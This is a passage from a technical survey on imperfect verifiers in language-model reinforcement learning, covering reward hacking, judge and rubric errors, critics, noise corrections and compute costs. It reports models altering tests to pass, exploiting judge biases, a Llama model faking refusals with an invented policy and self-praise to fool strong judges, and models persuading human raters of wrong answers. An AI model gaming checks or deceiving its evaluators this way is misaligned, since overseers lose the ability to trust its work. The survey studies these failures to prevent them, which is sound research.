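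OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions for the imitation stage. When it couldn't find an expression, it occasionally changed the test instead. The filter used the same faulty verifier, so it didn't remove these hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions that passed.

Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, two Qwen models (7 and 8 billion parameters) that had not learned to hack before did so in 80% to 90% of their outputs at the peak. They also solved fewer problems legitimately. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same solutions and almost never hacked.

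Khalifa and colleagues then used the true reward to remove every hack from the imitation data and repeated the training with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any version they tried. The exploit would still have worked because the verifier had not changed, but the model used it too rarely for training to reinforce it. Filtering therefore can't protect a model that discovers an exploit by itself, as two of the eight models did.

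They also tried penalties during reinforcement learning. A program compared the files before and after each attempt and deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward if a passing attempt had tampered with them. Hacking fell below 20% and the true reward kept improving. Larger penalties worked better, as one would expect, since a hack penalized by 0.25 still earns 0.75, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns 0.6 on average. Detection was easy here because every hack required an edit to the files, but a program can't detect an exploit so simply when it is part of an otherwise ordinary solution.

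Instructions not to modify the test reduced hacking but worked badly overall, because the true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 0.4 with the milder one.

A developer can also run the tests where the model can't change them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers graded each program in a separate environment, so changes the model made to its own environment could not affect the verifier. They also removed traces of the reference solution from the project files and had a judge look for reward hacking in the programs that passed. If the separation is complete, the model can't tamper with the verifier, but it can still exploit gaps in what the tests cover.

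### Training a critic alongside the generator

A fixed verifier gives the generator a fixed target. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model, the critic, to look for the generator's mistakes. For each output, the critic names one likely mistake, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external validator checks only that point. If the mistake is real, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

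The idea comes from rewriting what it means for an output to be correct. Let R(y, c) be 1 if output y meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. A correct output meets every requirement, so its lowest score on any of them is 1. Training should therefore find the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\min_{c} R(y,c)\right]$$

Checking every requirement may be impossible, because a program can have endless possible inputs. The critic instead tries to name a requirement that the output fails. Christiano described a similar division of labour in his exchange with Wentworth, in which AI systems find flaws and something more trustworthy confirms them.

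To see which parts matter, Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies. The validator used Wikipedia as its source. The table gives the average number of facts per biography.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Critic trained with the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
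| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

With a frozen critic, the model got a slightly higher share of facts right, partly by stating fewer facts. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The critic had begun to repeat minor variations of the same tests, which the generator learned to avoid failing. The drop probably wasn't only due to the generator making fewer errors, because the generator trained with an adapting critic improved more, and that critic's share stayed above 39%. On a standard set of programming problems, the generator's score rose from 91.5% to 93.3% with the adapting critic, compared with 92.1% with the frozen one.

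If one kind of mistake becomes common, an adapting critic gets more reward for looking for it, which lowers the generator's reward for making it. But when the validator's verdicts were random, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training, which shows that the critic can't compensate for an unreliable validator.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains the generator against a second model, which learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from demonstrations. The generator is rewarded for both passing the verifier and resembling the demonstrations. On the Countdown-Code task, this method performed almost as well as training on the true reward and led to very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. The method depends on most demonstrations being honest, and the paper warns that it won't always prevent reward hacking.

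### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach leaves the verifier alone and adjusts its scores. With a and b again standing for the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and J for Youden's J, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each score r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-b}{J}$$

The correction subtracts b from each score and divides the result by J = a − b. A correct output's average score therefore changes from a to 1, and a wrong output's from b to 0. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.14 and a failure as −0.29. Single scores are still often wrong, but on average they equal the true reward.

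GRPO's advantage formula would cancel this correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free scores would have. They estimate a and b once, by taking the known correct answers to 20% of the training problems, altering half of those answers to be wrong, and running the verifier on all of them.

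Among real verifiers, the correction helped most with the overly strict mathematics reward model mentioned earlier. A small Llama model reached 59.2% on school arithmetic with the correction and 52.5% without it. In tests with random errors added to perfect scores, the correction usually recovered part of the lost accuracy. The same Llama model did better with corrected scores (71.0%) than with perfect ones (65.7%), so something other than removing errors must have contributed.

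Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also derive a correction that needs only the rate of false negatives. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run scored 20.4. With real verifiers, the correction raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

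Neither correction addresses exploits, because both assume that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. In the earlier example of an exploit that always passes, b starts at about 2.5% and J at 0.975. After correction, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as about −0.03, so the exploit still earns 1 while an honest attempt earns about 0.59 on average. Training therefore favours the exploit as before. Re-estimating the rates as the exploit spreads would make the problem worse, because J falls and dividing by a smaller J enlarges the updates towards the exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploit.

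### What each repair can guarantee

Changing what is checked can rule out a whole class of exploits, however hard the generator searches. If renaming the trains never affects whether a rule is correct, then a correct rule still passes after the renaming, and an answer that works only with the original names must be wrong. Testing answers on renamed trains therefore removes false positives without adding false negatives. This guarantee assumes that the designer has identified a change that never affects correctness and that the checking program works. It covers only exploits that depend on what the change alters.

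Patching offers a narrower guarantee. A new test that rejects a known exploit, as Rajan requires, will keep rejecting that exact exploit if the test gives the same result every time. Retraining a judge doesn't guarantee even this, because it only makes the judge less likely to approve such outputs. Patches are most useful when a few exploits work on many tasks, because blocking one exploit then protects many tasks from it.

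A critic could in principle cover flaws that nobody has listed. If the critic always finds a failed requirement when there is one, and the validator always judges that requirement correctly, the generator's reward equals the true reward. Real critics miss some failures, and an output with a flaw that they miss often enough can still get a higher reward than an honest attempt. Training the critic can raise its detection rate, but no theorem guarantees that it will keep up with the generator. The generator may also learn to deceive the validator, although judging one requirement is easier than judging the whole output.

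## Training experiments with judges, rubrics and human raters

Medical advice, essays and research plans have no answer key. Developers can still train models on such tasks by having people or a language model score the outputs, but they then have to decide what makes an output good as well as recognise a good one.

Competent raters often disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 60% of doctors prefer short answers to patients' questions and 40% prefer detailed ones. If a randomly chosen doctor compares a short answer with a detailed one, the short one wins 60% of the time, and training will tend to make every answer short. None of the doctors has made a mistake, but the outcome depends on whose preferences the designer counts and how.

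### Judge error and rubric error

To make scores more consistent, developers often give the judge a rubric of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

Suppose a rubric for a question about medicine for a feverish child requires the answer to give both the maximum daily dose and the minimum time between doses. A judge that gives credit for the dose alone has misapplied the criterion, which is judge error. If the rubric has no criterion about false statements, an answer can invent a drug interaction and still get full marks from a flawless judge, which is rubric error.

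If V is the verifier reward, R is the score that a flawless judge would give using the same rubric, and T is the true reward, then

$$V - T = (V - R) + (R - T)$$

The first bracket is judge error and the second is rubric error. A better judge reduces only the first.

### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Every question had its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later graded the outputs with the same rubrics.

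Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

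The share would also rise if the model stopped improving, because random changes in the grading would then make up more of the new credits, so a rising share alone doesn't prove reward hacking. But other measurements also point to it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. The trained models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak judge was therefore good enough for the first few hundred steps but not for the whole run.

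The researchers classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In roughly a third of them, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as in the dosage example. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The generator seems to have produced more and more answers that triggered the kinds of error the judge already made.

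To test whether the generator's strength mattered, the team repeated the medical run with the weak judge and generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger generators earned higher scores from the panel, but for all three sizes, the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Across these sizes, the judge's accuracy mattered much more than its strength relative to the generator's, although each size had only one run.

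Some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, the model agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge once the rubrics exist. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it:

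$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer could use that peak to decide when to stop training.

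With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria before training, but it didn't identify which ones applied unless the rubric listed them.

### Accurate judging with an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the model's answers from before and after training. When it used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The same three models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

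| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weights may explain this result. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, but did slightly worse on the avoidance criteria. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with different weights, so this explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation.

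With the strong judge, the overall rating fell less than half as much in medicine as it did with the weak judge, and about a fifth as much in science. But it still fell in both subjects, and even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could not have added the penalties the rubric lacked.

The ratings without rubrics also reflect a particular standard, because the panel was instructed to look for conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. A patient who wants every possibility covered might prefer some of the longer answers, but it is harder to think of a reasonable standard under which a loss of factual correctness would be an improvement.

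Other experiments changed the rubrics themselves. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, rubrics written without a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one. In another, reversing the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some of them did much less harm. An incomplete rubric can therefore still improve a model, especially early in training, when the benefit of adding the listed content outweighs the harm from unlisted faults.

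### How soon a generator finds a judge's bias

A judge can also reward features that have nothing to do with quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases to see how soon a generator would exploit them. A judge with 27 billion parameters scored each output against a rubric, and a second copy checked for one feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. The reward was

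$$V = R_{\text{judge}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 otherwise. The generator, Qwen3-4B, trained either on instructions with detailed requirements or on health questions from HealthBench.

The table compares the start of exploitation with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

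| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the model found features sooner if they were more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever features come with them, an effect similar to the leakage term in Moya and colleagues' mathematical model. But each task had only three features, and the model may have produced some of them more often from the start. It never exploited a bonus for blessing phrases on the instruction task or for a fixed format on the health task, probably because it almost never produced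 these features there.

A bias in the reward can do serious damage even if the model takes hundreds of training steps to find it. Training without a bonus raised the model's health score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score ended at 36.1. The judge was almost seven times the generator's size, which gave no protection because the bias was part of the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether larger judges naturally have fewer biases.

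Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency directly, using mathematics problems and judges with reference answers. For each kind of empty or misleading output, they measured the share p of the generator's outputs that were of this kind and the share b of them that the judge accepted. With N outputs per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

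$$E = Npb$$

With 256 outputs per step, an exploit that appears in 2% of outputs and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. The generator naturally produced exploits far too rarely for exploitation to develop within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples of them. In all 12 main runs where the generator exploited the judge, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest E. It was also the exploit the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs.

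All 12 runs used hard problems, where an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded output in its group. Of two related judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the other was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted some of the planted exploits more often, which its accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal.

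Developers may be able to detect such a bias from the training record if they know what good answers look like. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the tasks, rubrics, outputs and scores without telling it what the planted bias was. The agent located the start of exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the runs.

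### Over-optimised reward models

Before developers used language models as judges, they usually trained a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which output they would prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied the effects of optimising a generator too hard against such a model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained generators against the smaller ones and scored the outputs with the large one. The scores given by both the small and large models rose at first, but later the large model's scores fell while the small model's kept rising.

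For reinforcement learning, the change in the large model's score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak was higher and came later, but a decline still followed. Larger generators gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. Here too, the evaluator's quality mattered more than its size relative to the generator.

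### Reasoning judges and a fooled evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with current judges. GPT-OSS-120B stood in for the true reward. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used them to train three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning first all led to severe reward hacking, even one with 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, as in Gao's experiments. Neither a penalty for moving away from the starting model nor rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B prevented it.

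When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the evaluator's scores rose along with the judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The researchers read the outputs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it had stopped doing the tasks, even though its scores looked like those of successful training. Asked for an essay about good habits, it refused on the grounds that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, added a favourable assessment of the refusal and made up a policy banning the request. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy.

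GPT-OSS-120B gave these outputs high scores, and rewriting its instructions to target the trick didn't prevent this. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. As the judge on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the Llama model 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two generators did not do as well on that benchmark.

Training against a judge with only 4 billion parameters had therefore produced a generator that could fool a much stronger evaluator. One likely reason is that the small judge had learned from the evaluator's written reasoning and so may have acquired the same weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the trained generators fooled only the judge used in training. But the generator also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so different models must share some weaknesses.

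Agreement with the evaluator on ordinary outputs did not predict these results. The largest non-reasoning judge, given rubrics, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, and the reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3.

This also affects how much one can conclude from Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge. Their results show no sign of a similar trick. But their medical runs stopped before step 500, and one might have emerged in a longer run, although steps in the two experiments aren't the same size. Judging specific criteria separately may also leave less room for this kind of deception than giving a single overall score.

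### A judge with reference actions

The judge in *Gaia2* has a narrower task. Agents in this benchmark carry out requests on a simulated phone, and people wrote down the actions each request requires. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only compares free text with the reference. The combined verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts. When the same model judged whole attempts by itself, agreement was 72%, mostly because it accepted too many failed attempts.

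Llama 3.3 70B could complete only 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but with the reference actions it could grade agents that completed up to 42%. Agreement was 96% with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, no better than with Llama. An evaluator can be much weaker than the generator when the reference already supplies most of the judgement.

The exploit described earlier, in which the agent filled its messages with code, arose in search tasks, where the judge had the most to decide because the verifier checks only the agent's final message. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the software behind the benchmark, reports that the exploit occurred in the first training experiments, which used an initial version of the verifier. The style check stopped it without a stronger judge. The 98% figure comes from an audit of fixed outputs, and such audits give little evidence of how a verifier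 performs against a generator trained to fool it.

### People as evaluators

Human raters can be fooled too. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests a person would try.

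The raters may well have been able to answer the questions themselves, but they had only a few minutes, and checking an argument against a long passage or testing a program thoroughly takes longer. An evaluator who knows more than the generator can still reward persuasive errors if each check is too brief.

The later experiments found the same problem in model judges, but people and models aren't always fooled by the same outputs. Anyone reading the Llama model's outputs would notice refusals in place of essays, but GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 gave them high marks. Running the programs against a full set of tests would expose many of the errors that Wen's raters missed. Adding an evaluator with different weaknesses may therefore help more than adding a stronger one with the same weaknesses. In the OpenAI experiments described earlier, people found more flaws when they had critiques from a model,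 but those experiments didn't train a generator to win the assisted raters' approval.

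## Cost studies: the compute a judged reward needs

Replacing an answer key with a judge increases the compute needed for training. Both kinds of reward require compute to generate outputs, but a judge also uses compute to check them. A judge that makes mistakes also gives a weaker training signal, so the model needs more outputs to learn the same thing.

### Generating and checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple formula for the cost of generating and checking. A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it writes. Suppose it writes S solutions to a problem and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution. The compute is then proportional to

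$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

One unit is the compute needed to write one solution, and λ is the number of units one check takes. Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 for models they had fine-tuned to check solutions step by step, and to 1 for models they only prompted to do so. With λ = 2, writing ten solutions and checking each once takes 30 units, 20 of them for checking.

The formula assumes that the same model writes and checks. If the judge is a different model, λ must also be multiplied by the ratio of the judge's size to the generator's. Wang and colleagues used two copies of a 27-billion-parameter judge to score a 4-billion-parameter generator. If each copy processed as many tokens as the generator wrote, judging would have taken 13.5 times the compute of generating. A rubric increases the compute further if the judge scores each criterion in a separate call.

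The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, but even a judge that gives a one-word verdict has to read the output. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, though it is much faster because a chip can process many tokens of a finished text at once.

Singhi and colleagues used the formula to compare two ways of answering a question. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and gives the most common answer. In the alternative, it writes fewer solutions, checks each one several times and picks the one with the best average score. With 32 checks per solution, Llama-3.1-8B needed only a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting. But with λ = 2, those checks raise the compute per solution from 1 unit to 65. In total compute, checking needed 8 times as much as voting to match it, and 128 times as much for a gain of 3.8%.

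| Model and problems | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the gain shown | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Score almost doubled |

Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer may be too rare to win a vote. Voting also stopped improving at around 128 solutions, which left checking as one of the few uses for extra compute. Fine-tuning a model to check solutions reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of up to 16.

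These experiments measured how well a model answers questions, not how well it learns from a judge's scores. In training, the judge has to score every output instead of finding the best one, and majority voting, which needs less compute, is less dependable. A developer can use voting as a reward by treating the most common answer as correct, which takes almost no extra compute. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because when the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and were still correctly marked wrong. In a longer run from another study, the accuracy of such rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Voting is also of little use for essays, because no two are the same.

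### Extra outputs for a noisy judge

Each scored output contributes an update to the model's parameters, and training depends on the average of these updates. Outputs differ in many ways unrelated to correctness, so individual updates vary widely around the average. If the judge's errors are random, the useful part of the average equals its size under a perfect verifier multiplied by Youden's J, which is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

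The scatter stays about the same. Suppose half the outputs are correct and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often. It then accepts half the outputs, as a perfect verifier would, and its scores vary just as much. Averaging over N outputs reduces the scatter by a factor of √N, so

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{scatter}} \propto J\sqrt{N}$$

To keep this ratio constant as J falls, N has to grow as 1/J². A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore needs about four times as many outputs as a perfect verifier. Combining this with the formula of Singhi and colleagues gives the relative cost of an equally clear signal:

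$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{1+\lambda V}{J^2}$$

A perfect verifier that costs nothing to run has a relative cost of 1.

The figures in this example come from this formula, not from a published experiment. In the example, half the outputs are correct, and each judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs, so J is 0.6. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and J rises to 0.79.

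| Judges per output | J | Relative cost, λ = 2 | Relative cost, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 20.6 | 2.1 |

When a check is twice as long as an output, a developer is better off using one judge and generating more outputs. When it is a tenth as long, using three judges instead of one cuts compute by about a third, but adding six more saves nothing further. One judge and three need the same compute when a check is about 0.6 times as long as an output (λ ≈ 0.6).

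A single, more accurate judge can be a better use of compute than a panel. A judge that is right 90% of the time has a J of 0.8. Even if it used nine times as much compute per check as the low-compute judge in the last column, it would need less compute in total than that judge working alone.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to update the parameters. By a common rule of thumb, an update takes about 6P operations per token, three times as many as writing the token. Including updates raises the compute needed for each extra output, so a more accurate judge saves more. With λ = 2, the relative compute becomes 16.7 for one judge and 15.9 for three, so the panel now needs slightly less. However, operation counts are an imperfect measure of the resources used, because chips perform updates more efficiently than they write text.

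Training with a noisy judge may also take fewer extra outputs than 1/J² suggests. If each update averages over so many outputs that scatter hardly matters, learning slows only in proportion to J, as in the equation of Rad and colleagues. With a J of 0.6, training then takes about 1.7 times as many outputs instead of 2.8. Even that difference may barely show after a long run, as when Plesner and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards, which also gives a J of 0.6.

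However, the derivation assumes that the judge's errors on different outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of answer matchers in which errors on eight outputs for the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. Sampling more outputs for a question that the verifier handles badly adds little information, so a developer would do better to sample outputs for new questions instead.

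### Judges that make the same mistakes

The savings from a panel also depend on its members making different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

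If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation between the judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

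All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, including one about which of two responses is better, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, but collecting them may cost less than running nine judges on millions of outputs.

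Using judges from different companies helped little, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. When Kohli had the judges reason before answering, which took more compute, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one unstable method that did better on one set of questions and worse on another.

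Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the judges may have agreed on a defensible reading of those that most people didn't share. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli did not train a model against the panel, and correlations between judges may differ for essays or code.

A correlation of this size would change the earlier example. Suppose all the judges give the same verdict on 39.1% of outputs, right 80% of the time, and judge independently on the rest. A panel of three then has a J of 0.72, and a panel of nine has a J of 0.82. With λ = 0.1, the relative compute is 2.5 for three judges and 2.8 for nine, so the larger panel wastes compute.

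This calculation is still generous because it assumes that shared errors fall randomly across outputs. In practice, judges often share an error because they react to the same feature. Kohli found a sign of this in the cases where all nine judges were wrong. About half of those errors were false findings of a contradiction, although "contradiction" was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

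More compute cannot remove a judge's bias. Suppose padded answers are really 0.1 points worse than concise ones, but every judge overrates padding by 0.2 points, and each comparison also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single comparison then favours the padded answer 58% of the time. If the developer averages 100 comparisons, the random errors nearly cancel but the bias remains, and the padded answer wins 98% of the time. Generating more outputs has the same effect, because training averages over them too. The 1/J² rule therefore applies only to random errors. Bias that more outputs cannot remove is one reason why the weak and strong rubric judges of Mahmoud and colleagues led to different results even though they used the same rubrics.

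### What better verifiers cost and gain in training

For mathematics problems with answer keys, developers can limit compute by running a rule-based matcher first and a model only when the matcher rejects an answer. If a share u of the outputs reaches the model, the compute per output is 1 + λu.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *TinyV* to recover false negatives. In a large set of mathematics problems, they found that 38.5% of the answers a common matcher rejected were correct. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to recognise such cases. It reads the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, but not the reasoning, and replies with one word. Using the verifier added only about 6% to the time per training step.

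The average score on four problem sets rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.17% to 59.97% for another. Much of the gain came from one set, which Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. On the other three sets, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. They also chose training questions that the matcher was known to fail on, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

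Training with a version of the verifier that reasons before it answers took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71, with comparable results. The short version takes little compute to run, but it relied on larger models to label the examples it learned from.

Huang and colleagues used a similar combination, but their second verifier was a general model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. Training took 25.7% longer, and the average score on six benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the matcher alone. The gap did not shrink when both runs went on longer. Training on more outputs can't make up for a matcher that keeps rejecting the same forms of answer, so the developer has to fix the verifier.

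A more accurate verifier isn't always worth the extra compute. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier to catch more false negatives, the generator learned at around step 450 to earn rewards with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. The best score from that run was 55.6, barely better than with the matcher, which takes almost no compute. On a second set of training problems, the run with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.5, against 58.7 with the matcher.

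An answer checker can be much more accurate on a test and still improve training only slightly. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of about 97% for its checker on a mixed test, compared with 65.9% for the Math-Verify library. The gap is partly due to multiple-choice and other questions that Math-Verify doesn't handle well. On mathematics alone, Math-Verify reached 86.7% and most versions of xVerify about 96%. In training, xVerify's higher accuracy brought only the 0.8 points that Gupta and Joshi report, perhaps because the model can learn to write answers in a form that the simpler matcher accepts.

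In the same tests, the commercial model GPT-4o graded the 6,122 answers for $13.09, or $20.15 when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on these answers but slightly lowered it on a second, more varied test. At those prices, scoring the roughly 5.3 million outputs of DeepSeek's main run would cost about $11,000 without reasoning and $17,000 with it, if the outputs were of similar length. A large developer could afford that, but GPT-4o only had to compare answers with a reference. An essay judge that applies 20 criteria in separate calls would need more than 100 million calls for a run of that size.

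### Human raters and slow tests

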